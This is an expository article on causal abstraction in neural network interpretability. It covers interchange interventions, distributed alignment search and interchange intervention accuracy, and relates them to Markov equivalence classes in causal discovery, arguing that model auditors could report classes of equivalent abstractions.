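# Equivalence classes of causal abstractions as the output of model auditing

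## Causal models, abstractions and interchange interventions

A causal abstraction is a small causal model that stands in for a larger one. When the larger model is a neural network, the abstraction is an algorithm with a few named variables and a map from each variable to part of the network's internal activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, use these abstractions to explain how a network gets from input to output. They often find that several incompatible abstractions fit the same experimental results. Statisticians who infer causal graphs from data have long had the same problem, so they describe the whole set of graphs that fit the data, called an equivalence class, instead of picking one. Model auditors, who inspect trained networks and must vouch for their behaviour, could likewise report a class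 of abstractions where they now report one.

An auditor wants an explanation of a network's behavior that also holds for cases nobody has tested. The auditor can inspect every weight and trace any single output through the arithmetic, but as the Stanford AI Lab points out in an introduction to causal abstraction, such a trace does not show whether the model is robust to a certain kind of input, treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. An explanation in terms of a few concepts can answer these questions if it is true of the network, but testing outputs alone cannot establish that it is. For example, a network that adds three numbers perfectly might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and the total would be the same for every input. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor has to change an intermediate value inside the network and observe the output,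 and such experiments cover only some of the possible changes.

### Causal models and a network small enough to run by hand

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the theory. It defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing it alone can change the output of the other's mechanism. A model is acyclic if no chain of parents leads from a variable back to itself. In an acyclic model, the values of the inputs determine the values of all the other variables.

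An intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Suppose X is a digit and Y is True exactly when X is greater than 5. If X is 3, Y is False. An intervention can set Y to True while X stays at 3, because it cuts the arrow from X to Y.

A neural network fits this definition. Each neuron's activation is a variable, and its mechanism is the weighted sum and non-linear function that compute it from the previous layer's activations. The auditor knows every mechanism and can set any activation to any value. The low-level causal model is therefore known, but which smaller model summarises it remains an open question.

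A common test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. Two algorithms for the task recur throughout the literature.

- "Both equalities" computes Y1 = (x1 = x2) and Y2 = (x3 = x4), and then answers whether Y1 equals Y2.
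- "Left equality" computes only Y1 = (x1 = x2), and then gets the answer in a single step from Y1, x3 and x4.

They give the same answer on every input and differ only in what they hold midway.

Geiger and colleagues handcraft a network for this task. A stripped-down relative of it, with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as the objects, is small enough to run on paper. Its first layer has four units, where ReLU(z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

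$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad u_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

The sum p = u1 + u2 is the distance between the first two objects, and q = u3 + u4 is the distance between the last two. A second layer then computes |p − q| and p + q, and the output score is |p − q| − 0.9(p + q). The network answers False if the score is above zero and True otherwise. If both pairs match, the score is 0. If one pair matches and the other lies a distance m apart, the score is 0.1m, which is positive. If neither matches, the score is at most −1.7. So the network solves the task, but we still have to say in what sense it runs one of the algorithms.

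### The alignment map and the commuting requirement

An alignment map links a network to an algorithm and has two parts. One part sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm plus a leftover group that corresponds to nothing. The other is a function for each group except the leftover one that translates the group's activations into a value of the algorithm's variable. Every value of that variable must have some activations that translate into it, but some activations may have no translation. In the small network, the group for Y1 is {u1, u2}, where (0, 0) translates to True and any other pair that an input can produce translates to False. The group for Y2 is {u3, u4}, which translates in the same way. The second layer goes into the leftover group. No input produces (u1, u2) = (1, 1), so that pair has no translation.

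The alignment map translates whole states of the network into states of the algorithm (a function usually written τ), and it also translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm (ω). The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L when, for every intervention i that has a translation,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here Solve returns the values of all variables under the intervention. The equation requires that intervening on the network, running it and then translating the result (left side) gives the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm (right side). Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this consistency equation the fundamental rule of abstraction and derive the main variants in the literature as special cases of it.

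When separate groups of neurons carry the separate variables, as above, the result is a constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such alignment breaks down into three operations, which show what an abstraction discards. Marginalisation removes variables, such as the second layer of the small network, and links their parents directly to their children. Variable merge combines a group of variables, such as u1 and u2, into one. Value merge treats different values as the same, so that distances of 1 and 2 both become "unequal". Marginalising Y2 out of "both equalities" leaves "left equality", so if the larger algorithm abstracts a network, the smaller one does too.

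Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced constructive abstraction in 2019, building on an earlier notion of exact transformations between causal models. According to Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, experimenters were already copying a neural network's activations on one input into its run on another by 2020, and Geiger and colleagues grounded that practice in causal abstraction in 2021.

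### Interchange interventions

Most settings of a network's activations, such as the pair (1, 1), have no high-level meaning, so experimenters use interchange interventions to produce settings that do. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activations of one group, then runs it on a base input while holding that group at the recorded values. The experimenter also makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

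Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 3, 2) and the source input is (2, 1, 3, 3). The output for the base is False because the first pair matches and the second does not. The intervention copies the source values of the left group {u1, u2}, which are (1, 0), into the base run. This makes p = 1 while q stays at 1, so the score becomes 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8 and the network outputs True. In "both equalities", Y1 = False comes from the source and Y2 = False from the base. These are equal, so the algorithm also outputs True. "Left equality" outputs True for the same reason.

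One match is weak evidence. Geiger and colleagues also use another hypothesis for comparison, "identity of first argument", in which the intermediate variable only copies x1 and the last step does all the comparing. If the left group held this copy, the same swap would replace x1 with 2 and turn the base into (2, 1, 3, 2). Neither pair matches, so this hypothesis also predicts True. Repeating the swap with a different source shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

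| Swap into the base (1, 1, 3, 2) | Network | Both equalities | Left equality | Identity of first argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left group from (2, 1, 3, 3) | True | True | True | True |
| Left group from (2, 2, 3, 3) | False | False | False | True |
| Right group from (2, 1, 3, 3) | True | True | no prediction | no prediction |

The copy hypothesis was bound to fail, because the left group has the value (0, 0) on both (1, 1, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 3, 3), so no function of those two units can recover x1. The bottom row separates the algorithms in another way, because "Left equality" has no variable for the second pair. It therefore implies nothing about the right group, and the swap cannot refute it.

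Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. An IIA of 1 over all possible interventions means the abstraction is exact, as far as one can tell from outputs. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which base and source are the same input, so a network can have perfect accuracy and still have an IIA below 1. IIA depends on which interventions the experimenter includes and how often. With three possible objects in four places, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. A computer can run all of these, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, so its reported IIA is an estimate from a sample.

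### Variables that no neuron carries alone

Constructive abstraction assumes that each concept has its own neurons. Often one neuron takes part in representing several concepts, and a neuron-by-neuron analysis then goes wrong in a way that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate with a two-neuron network for logical AND. The inputs are 0 or 1, and the hidden layer turns the input vector by 20 degrees:

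$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The natural guess that h1 stores the first input and h2 the second fails an interchange intervention with (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source. If the guess were right, transplanting h1 would make the output True, since both stored values would then be 1. But the transplanted h1 is 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the network outputs False.

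The guess is wrong, but this is the only one of the sixteen pairs of base and source for h1 on which the network and the prediction disagree, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94. An auditor who tried five pairs at random would see no failure about 72% of the time.

The swap works if the hidden vector is first turned back by 20 degrees. In the turned coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which corresponds to h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28 in the original neurons, and their sum of 1.88 exceeds the threshold. Each stored value lies along a direction that mixes both neurons. An algorithm that is a constructive abstraction only after such an invertible change of coordinates is a distributed abstraction, and its alignment map includes the change of coordinates. The swap is a distributed interchange intervention. It changes part of each neuron's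 activation while the rest still depends on the base input, so it is not an intervention in the simple sense of holding neurons constant. The 2025 theory broadens the definition of intervention to include it.

### Learning the alignment by gradient descent

In the AND network the right angle is known in advance. In general somebody has to find it, and the 2023 paper's answer is distributed alignment search, or DAS. The experimenter picks an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions to give each of the algorithm's variables. The unknown is an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and may reflect) the layer's activations. For one variable, with P the matrix that keeps that variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero, the swap turns the base activations into

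$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The network finishes its run from h′, and the matching swap in the algorithm gives the output the network should produce. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, summed over many bases and sources, and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce it. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen, so only the alignment changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching, another name for such transplants, in a transformed basis where a separate subspace collects the activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Plain DAS requires choosing the number of dimensions per variable by hand, while Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it through an adjustable mask.

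Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on three-layer networks that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. The results below are for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 dimensions per variable. Each DAS figure is the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation. The last column gives the paper's baseline, which searches blocks of neighbouring neurons without a rotation. Because the answers are balanced between True and False, chance would give 0.50.

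| Algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Neuron blocks, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Left equality | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of first argument | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The rotation makes the first-layer fit of "both equalities" perfect to two decimals, when it would otherwise have looked like a poor explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with held-out interventions. They again saw IIA fall in the third layer under linear maps, but the pattern disappeared when they allowed non-linear maps.

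The IIA of 0.90 for "left equality" may be too low. An alignment for "both equalities" also provides one for "left equality" if we keep the directions for Y1 and ignore those for Y2. If both rows describe the same trained network, as the set-up implies, then a nearly perfect alignment for "left equality" existed and three runs of gradient descent missed it. A high IIA proves that an alignment exists for the interventions tested, but a low IIA may only mean that the search failed. An auditor who rules out an algorithm because of a low IIA could therefore be rejecting a good explanation.

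A perfect IIA also doesn't settle what the aligned directions contain. In a second experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found directions with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable meaning "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". They then searched inside those directions for the identity of one of the words and reached an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The directions could equally well store the pair of words, with the network working out the relation later. The same check on the equality network found no trace of the first object inside the directions for left equality (0.50 to 0.51), so that network seems to store the relation itself.

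### Circuit first or algorithm first

DAS starts from a candidate algorithm, an order of work that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls "what-then-where". The reverse order, "where-then-what", starts from a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's computation that contains at least one path from inputs to outputs. Researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour of interest by itself, and they score it by circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. They then interpret the circuit by assigning a meaning to each component, so that each meaning can be computed from the meanings of the components that feed into it, just as each activation is computed from theirs.

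A researcher who starts from an algorithm can test it precisely but has no systematic way to generate candidates, so in practice people propose a few by hand and never test the algorithms they didn't think of. A researcher who starts from a circuit needs no initial hypothesis, but any realistic network has far too many subgraphs to enumerate, and the usual methods evaluate components one at a time. In the 2025 theory, Geiger and colleagues show that a claim of the form "this circuit suffices for that behaviour" is itself a causal abstraction, but a very coarse one with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether all the other connections have been cut. None of these variables represents what the circuit's parts compute, which an auditor needs to know to predict untested cases. That information has to come from interpreting the circuit. In small networks, Méloux and colleagues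 found that neither approach leads to a single answer.

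## Markov equivalence: causal graphs that data cannot tell apart

Statisticians who infer causes from measurements have an exact description of this kind of ambiguity. Unlike in the deterministic models above, a variable's parents in their causal models fix only the probabilities of its values. The analyst usually knows none of the mechanisms and has only data, such as a table of patients with their dose, blood pressure and recovery, from which to recover the causal graph. This graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) worked out which graphs such data can never distinguish.

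### How a graph implies independences

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same holds once we know the third. A causal graph implies statements of this kind because it restricts how the joint probability can break up into factors. If the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), there is one factor per variable, conditional on that variable's parents:

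$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

In one example of the chain X→Y→Z, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, Y matches X with probability 0.9, and Z matches Y with probability 0.8. X and Z are dependent, since Z = 1 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 when X = 1 and 0.26 when X = 0. But when Y = 1, the probability that Z = 1 is 0.8 whatever X is, and when Y = 0, it is 0.2 whatever X is. So X and Z are conditionally independent given Y.

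Bayes' rule lets us turn the arrows around without changing any probability:

$$P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y) \;=\; P(y)P(x|y)P(z|y) \;=\; P(z)P(y|z)P(x|y)$$

The left side is the chain, the middle is the fork X←Y→Z, and the right side is the reverse chain X←Y←Z. With the numbers above, the probability that all three variables equal 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 in every version. Verma and Pearl call two graphs equivalent if each can produce every distribution the other can, given suitable probabilities. These three graphs are equivalent because the same conversion works for any other numbers. Collecting more data can't distinguish them, because they imply the same frequencies.

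Conditioning on the middle variable removes dependence between X and Z in a chain or a fork, but creates dependence in a collider, X→Y←Z. Suppose X and Z are independent fair coin flips, and Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Given Y = 1, the probability that Z = 1 is 2/3, but if we also learn that X = 0, Z must be 1.

The same pattern holds in larger graphs, where a rule called d-separation identifies the conditional independences a graph implies. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) defines a path between two variables as active, given a set of known variables, if every collider on the path is in the set or has a descendant in it, and no other variable along the path is in the set. If no path between two variables is active, the graph implies that they are conditionally independent given that set. Graphs that imply the same conditional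 independences form a Markov equivalence class.

### The criterion and the essential graph

Comparing two large graphs by listing every independence would take far too long. Verma and Pearl found a faster test, which is that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. The adjacencies, also called the skeleton, are the pairs of variables with an arrow between them in either direction. An unshielded collider is a pattern a→c←b in which a and b are not adjacent.

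We can determine both features from the independences. Two variables are joined by an arrow exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. Suppose a and b are both adjacent to c but not to each other. If c is a collider between them, no set that separates a from b contains c; otherwise, every such set does. When a and b are adjacent, no set separates them, so we can't use this test to find the direction of the arrows. This is why shielded colliders don't count.

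The essential graph, or CPDAG, represents a whole class, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain line where its direction varies. The chain, the reverse chain and the fork together give X—Y—Z. The collider has the same skeleton but is the only member of its class, so it is its own essential graph. One skeleton can therefore belong to several classes. Sharma (2023), in *A Fixed-Parameter Tractable Algorithm for Counting Markov Equivalence Classes*, studied how many classes share a given skeleton and knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem.

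Colliders often determine the direction of other arrows too. If we add a fourth variable W to the collider X→Y←Z, with Y→W as its only arrow, reversing that arrow would create a new unshielded collider, X→Y←W. Every member of the class must therefore have Y→W, so the class still contains a single graph. If we instead add W to the end of the chain X—Y—Z without creating a collider, no arrow's direction is determined and the class contains four graphs.

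The lines in an essential graph cannot all be directed independently. X—Y—Z has two lines and so four possible orientations, but one of them is the collider X→Y←Z, which belongs to a different equivalence class. An orientation is valid only if it creates no new unshielded collider and no directed cycle.

Verma and Pearl also describe how to build this drawing from data. The analyst draws a line between every pair of variables that no set of other variables separates, marks the unshielded colliders, and then directs any line that has only one legal direction left.

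### How many graphs a class holds

The size of a class measures how much the data leave open. The worst case is a complete graph, in which every pair of variables is adjacent. It has no unshielded colliders, so all its acyclic orientations are equivalent. Each ordering of the variables gives a different orientation, with all arrows running from earlier to later variables, so n variables have n! equivalent graphs, or 3,628,800 for ten variables.

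Typical classes may be much smaller. *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in complete enumerations up to ten variables, classes contained about four DAGs on average and about a quarter had only one member. But most DAGs are dense, so a uniform average is a poor guide to the sparse graphs that analysts usually expect in practice. Jahn and colleagues proved that classes of sparse graphs can be exponentially large. Their argument uses the fact that reversing an arrow v→w keeps a graph in its class exactly if v and w have the same parents apart from v. If k such arrows have no endpoints in common, we can reverse any combination of them, so the class has at least 2^k members. Sparse random graphs contain many such arrows near their sources.

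Counting the DAGs in a particular class exactly was hard for a long time. For n variables, exhaustive search can take on the order of n! steps, and later methods still needed up to about 2^n · n^4. Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz (2020), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, Clique-Picking. A clique is a set of variables that are all adjacent to one another, and it is maximal if no other variable can join it.

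1. Remove the arrows from the essential graph and keep the lines. What remains falls into separate components, and directing one legally never restricts another. The size of the class is the product of the components' counts, so a component with three legal orientations and another with two give six graphs.
2. In one component, pick a maximal clique and put its k variables first in the causal order. They can stand in k! orders. All lines that leave the clique now point outwards, which may settle further lines. The lines still open form smaller components, and these are the same for all k! orders, so the algorithm solves them only once and multiplies.
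3. Do this for every maximal clique and add the results. No orientation goes missing, because each one fits some order that begins with a maximal clique.
4. Correct for double counting, since one orientation may fit orders that begin with different cliques. The algorithm arranges the cliques in a tree. At each clique it leaves out the orders that begin with an overlap between neighbouring cliques on the path from the root. Such a tree always exists here because the components are chordal: every cycle of four or more variables has a line cutting across it.
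5. Store each count for reuse. A component with m maximal cliques leads to at most 2m − 1 different subproblems, which keeps the total time polynomial.

The class can be counted by hand for a component with four variables in which only 1 and 4 are not adjacent. Its maximal cliques are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, which overlap in {2, 3}. With {1, 2, 3} as the root, the clique has 3! = 6 orders, and each one fixes the arrows to variable 4, so this clique contributes six members. The clique {2, 3, 4} also has six orders, but two of them, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4, begin with the overlap and give members already counted. The other four orders bring the class to 10 members. Including the two duplicates would give 12, even though the orders 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 1, for example, produce the same arrows.

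Earlier algorithms were slower because they fixed a single source variable at a time, which left larger pieces to solve. On one family of random chordal graphs with up to 4,096 variables, Clique-Picking solved every instance in under a minute, while three competing programs failed on graphs with more than 1,024. The journal version, *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2023), gives a worst-case running time on the order of n^4 steps.

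The same counts allow uniform sampling, which gives every member of the class an equal chance. The sampler draws a clique with probability proportional to the number of orientations counted there, draws one of its permitted orders, and repeats both steps in the smaller components. Directing the lines one at a time by coin flip would be simpler but biased. In X—Y—Z, if the X—Y line is directed first, half the flips give X→Y, which forces Y→Z. The chain X→Y→Z would therefore have probability 1/2, and the fork and reverse chain 1/4 each.

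For small classes, it may be easier to list all the members. *Efficient Enumeration of Markov Equivalent DAGs* (Wienöbst, Luttermann and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that does this, and the time between one graph and the next grows only linearly with the size of the graph. An analyst can then compute a causal effect in each member and report all the answers.

Wienöbst and colleagues also proved that the counting problem becomes #P-complete in general if the analyst adds outside knowledge, such as the direction of a particular arrow. Computer scientists don't expect #P-complete problems to have polynomial-time algorithms.

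### Equivalence after interventions

Experiments can distinguish between DAGs that are equivalent under passive observation. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, consider experiments with hard interventions, which remove all the arrows into a set of target variables. The resulting graph is the intervention graph. Passive observation counts as an experiment with no targets. Two DAGs are interventionally equivalent for a list of experiments if they can produce the same distributions across all of them. Hauser and Bühlmann proved that this holds exactly when, for every experiment on the list, the two DAGs' intervention graphs have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders.

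In the three-variable example, intervening on Y cuts X→Y in the chain, leaving only the link between Y and Z. In the reverse chain it cuts Z→Y, leaving only the link between X and Y, and in the fork it cuts nothing. The three resulting skeletons differ, so this one experiment distinguishes all three graphs. Intervening on X cuts nothing in the chain, but it cuts Y→X in both the reverse chain and the fork. Those two then share a skeleton, a single link between Y and Z, and remain equivalent. The table gives the probabilities that each graph predicts from the numbers above.

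| Experiment | Chain X→Y→Z | Reverse chain X←Y←Z | Fork X←Y→Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | X = 1: 0.50; Z = 1: 0.50 | X = 1: 0.50; Z = 1: 0.50 | X = 1: 0.50; Z = 1: 0.50 |
| Set Y to 1 | X = 1: 0.50; Z = 1: 0.80 | X = 1: 0.90; Z = 1: 0.50 | X = 1: 0.90; Z = 1: 0.80 |
| Set X to 1 | Y = 1: 0.90; Z = 1: 0.74 | Y = 1: 0.50; Z = 1: 0.50 | Y = 1: 0.50; Z = 1: 0.50 |

So intervening on X identifies the graph if it is the chain. Otherwise two candidates remain, and repeating the experiment will never distinguish them.

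Hauser and Bühlmann's theorem requires that, for each variable, at least one experiment does not intervene on it. Suppose there are only two variables, and the only data come from an intervention on the first. If the true graph is 1←2, the intervention cuts its only arrow, and the data look the same as if the variables were unconnected. Adding passive observations satisfies the condition for every variable.

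An interventional class has its own essential graph, with an arrow wherever all remaining members have the same arrow. An experiment determines the direction of every line that has exactly one end among its targets, and those arrows may determine the directions of lines further away. In the four-variable component with ten members, intervening on variable 1 splits the class into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, while intervening on variable 2 gives groups of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Which group remains depends on the true graph. The remaining undirected parts are again chordal and can be directed independently of one another, so Clique-Picking can also count and sample interventional classes. The number of experiments needed to identify a graph depends on the choice of targets.

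Many real interventions are less drastic. For example, a drug may weaken a gene's response to its regulators without abolishing it. In *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions*, Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) extended the theory to such soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its parents but may leave the arrows in place. They add a node for each experiment, with arrows to its targets, and apply Verma and Pearl's criterion to the enlarged graphs. When passive data are also available, soft interventions lead to the same classes as hard ones.

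The three-variable example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a soft intervention disturbs Y's mechanism. In the chain, the rate at which X and Y match might fall from 0.9 to 0.7, while Z still matches Y at a rate of 0.8. In the reverse chain, the match rate between Y and Z changes instead. In the fork, Y has no parents, so the intervention can change how often Y is 1 but not either match rate. The analyst can tell the graphs apart by comparing the rates before and after the intervention, which requires passive data from before it. Without that data, hard interventions are again more informative. Hard interventions on each of two connected variables in turn reveal the direction of the arrow between them, but soft interventions do not.

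Hard and soft interventions are also no longer equally informative when some variables are hidden. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2025) gives an example with a chain A→B→C in which an unmeasured variable influences both B and C. A second graph is the same but adds an arrow A→C. Passive data can't distinguish the two. Blocking the route through B requires conditioning on B, but B is also a collider between A and the hidden cause, so conditioning on it opens another route from A to C. A soft intervention on B doesn't solve this problem. A hard intervention cuts all the arrows into B, which makes A and C independent in the first graph but leaves them dependent in the second.

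Zhou and colleagues decide equivalence in this setting by comparing the experiments in pairs. For each pair, they draw two copies of the variables, one per experiment, and add a node that points to the variables on which the two experiments differ. They then reduce the result to a graph over only the measured variables. Two causal graphs are equivalent if their reduced graphs have the same skeletons, the same unshielded colliders, and the same colliders of certain other kinds that matter only when there are hidden causes.

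Zhou and colleagues also compared hard and soft interventions by sampling 30 random graphs of each size, with two experiments per graph. For three measured variables there are 200 possible graphs, and the average class held 19.5 of them under hard interventions and 30.6 under soft ones. For four variables the averages were 677 and 1,219 out of 34,752. The standard errors are large, around a third of the average in the four-variable case, but hard interventions produced smaller classes on average at every size they tested. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) addresses the further problem that what happens after an intervention can affect which cases end up in the data.

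### What the theory assumes

All of this assumes the Markov condition, that every separation in the true graph appears as an independence in the data. To infer the graph from the data, we also need the converse, faithfulness, which is that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the graph. Without faithfulness, a complete graph whose X→Z arrow has no effect would fit the chain's data just as well.

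Faithfulness can fail when two influences cancel. Let Y = X + N and Z = Y − X + M, where N and M are independent noise. X influences Z directly and also through Y, but the two effects cancel and leave Z = N + M. X and Z are then independent, but become dependent once we know Y. An analyst who assumes faithfulness will infer the collider X→Y←Z, which omits the arrow from X to Z and reverses the arrow from Y to Z.

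Faithfulness can also fail without effects along two paths cancelling exactly. Let X and Z be fair coins and let Y be 1 exactly when they differ. Each pair of variables is independent, so a faithful graph would have no arrows, yet any two of the variables determine the third. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) proposes a weaker assumption that makes it possible to detect such exclusive-or relations and recover part of the graph.

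The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations are rare. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) proves that, for discrete variables, the parameter settings that violate it have measure zero, so a setting drawn at random from a continuous distribution would violate it with probability zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extends the idea to nonparametric models, where unfaithful distributions are nowhere dense. These results are reassuring if the true parameters are drawn at random and the sample is unlimited. With limited data, near-cancellations look like exact ones, so an algorithm needs dependences that are clearly different from zero. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that this stronger requirement can be quite restrictive even for three variables.

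Hauser and Bühlmann also assume that every combination of values has positive probability density, which rules out a variable that is an exact function of its parents. The basic theory excludes cycles and assumes nothing about the form of the mechanisms. Analysts who assume a particular form, such as linear effects with non-Gaussian noise, can sometimes determine the direction of arrows that independences leave undetermined.

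Finally, the theory takes the list of variables as given. The graphs in an ordinary Markov equivalence class have the same variables and adjacencies and differ only in the directions of some arrows. If nobody had measured Y in the example, the analyst would see only that X and Z are dependent, which fits X→Z, X←Z or a hidden common cause. Jahn and colleagues studied random graphs that allow hidden common causes and found that the expected class size grows at least exponentially in the square of the number of measured variables. Equivalent graphs of this kind can even differ in which variables are adjacent.

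## When two causal abstractions are equivalent

The graphs in a Markov equivalence class all have the same variables, but two abstractions of one network can differ in their variables, in the values those variables take, and in the activations they stand for. Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, argues that models with different variables need their own notion of equivalence. Markov equivalence suits an analyst who has to learn a model from data, but the functions in two Markov equivalent models may have nothing in common. An auditor can use a much stricter standard, because the auditor knows each candidate abstraction completely and can compute what it predicts for any intervention. Two candidates can then be called equivalent if their predictions match, as long as the auditor states which predictions have to match.

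### Predictions on a stated set of interventions

A candidate is a pair: a high-level model and an alignment map. The same model with a different map is a different candidate, because it predicts the effects of changing different activations. Let X be a set of inputs and I a set of interventions on the network. To get a prediction from a candidate, translate the input and the intervention with the alignment map and run the high-level model. Candidates A and B are equivalent relative to X and I if

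$$\mathrm{pred}_A(x,i)=\mathrm{pred}_B(x,i)\quad\text{for every } x\in X \text{ and } i\in I$$

Here "no prediction" counts as a distinct answer, because otherwise the relation would not sort candidates into classes. In the small equality network, "left equality" makes no prediction about the right group of units. Its predictions match those of "both equalities" wherever both models make one. They also match those of a false model in which the right group stores a copy of x3, again wherever both make one. But "both equalities" and the false model make different predictions about the right group, so they can't share a class.

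The relation gets stricter as I grows, so adding interventions can split a class but never merge two. If I contains no interventions, equivalent candidates only have to give the same outputs. If I contains the interventions the auditor has run, they also have to make the same predictions for those. The version space is the class of candidates whose predictions all came true. If I contains every admissible intervention, no permitted experiment can distinguish two equivalent candidates.

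Accepted candidates are guaranteed to form an equivalence class only if the auditor requires a perfect match. If the auditor instead accepts any candidate with an IIA of at least 0.9, two accepted candidates can each be wrong on a different tenth of the swaps and so disagree with each other on a fifth of them. The accepted candidates are then all fairly close to the network, but they no longer form an equivalence class.

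Someone also has to decide which interventions are admissible. In practice, Geiger and colleagues admit only interchange interventions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, require candidates to agree only on admissible interventions up to a certain cost. Lorenz and Tull build the choice into abstraction itself, which they define relative to a list of queries. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that in most applications it is ambiguous which actions count as interventions on a high-level variable, and that appealing to a lower level only moves the problem to that level. Neural networks are an exception because the basic operation, setting a neuron's activation, is clear.

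### Four ways to have several abstractions

Two abstractions can differ only in how they label their states. In the equality network, for example, one might use True for a matching pair and the other False, with the last step adjusted to compensate. Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one translation between the states of two models a bijective translation, and they prove that it always preserves the effects of interventions. Similarly, if DAS finds eight dimensions for a variable, rotating the axes within those eight changes the matrix R but not the swap, because the swap transplants the whole eight-dimensional subspace. Two runs of DAS can therefore find the same subspace but return different matrices.

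Abstractions can also describe the same mechanism in more or less detail. In the equality network, the left group of units could stand for the signed difference between the first two objects (five values), the distance between them (three values) or whether they match (two values). All three descriptions are true, and they predict the same outputs because the output depends only on whether each distance is zero. Dropping a variable is a little different from merging values, because adding swaps of the right group to I makes "left equality" and "both equalities" no longer equivalent, though both remain true.

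Beckers's definition is meant for such cases. He counts two models as equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information about their common variables. With respect to C and E, a model in which E copies C is equivalent to one in which D copies C and E copies D. Likewise, a model with E = 2C is equivalent to one in which A and B each copy C and E = A + B. The number of steps or paths doesn't matter to him, because one can nearly always insert another step. If two models have the same variables, they are equivalent only if they are identical.

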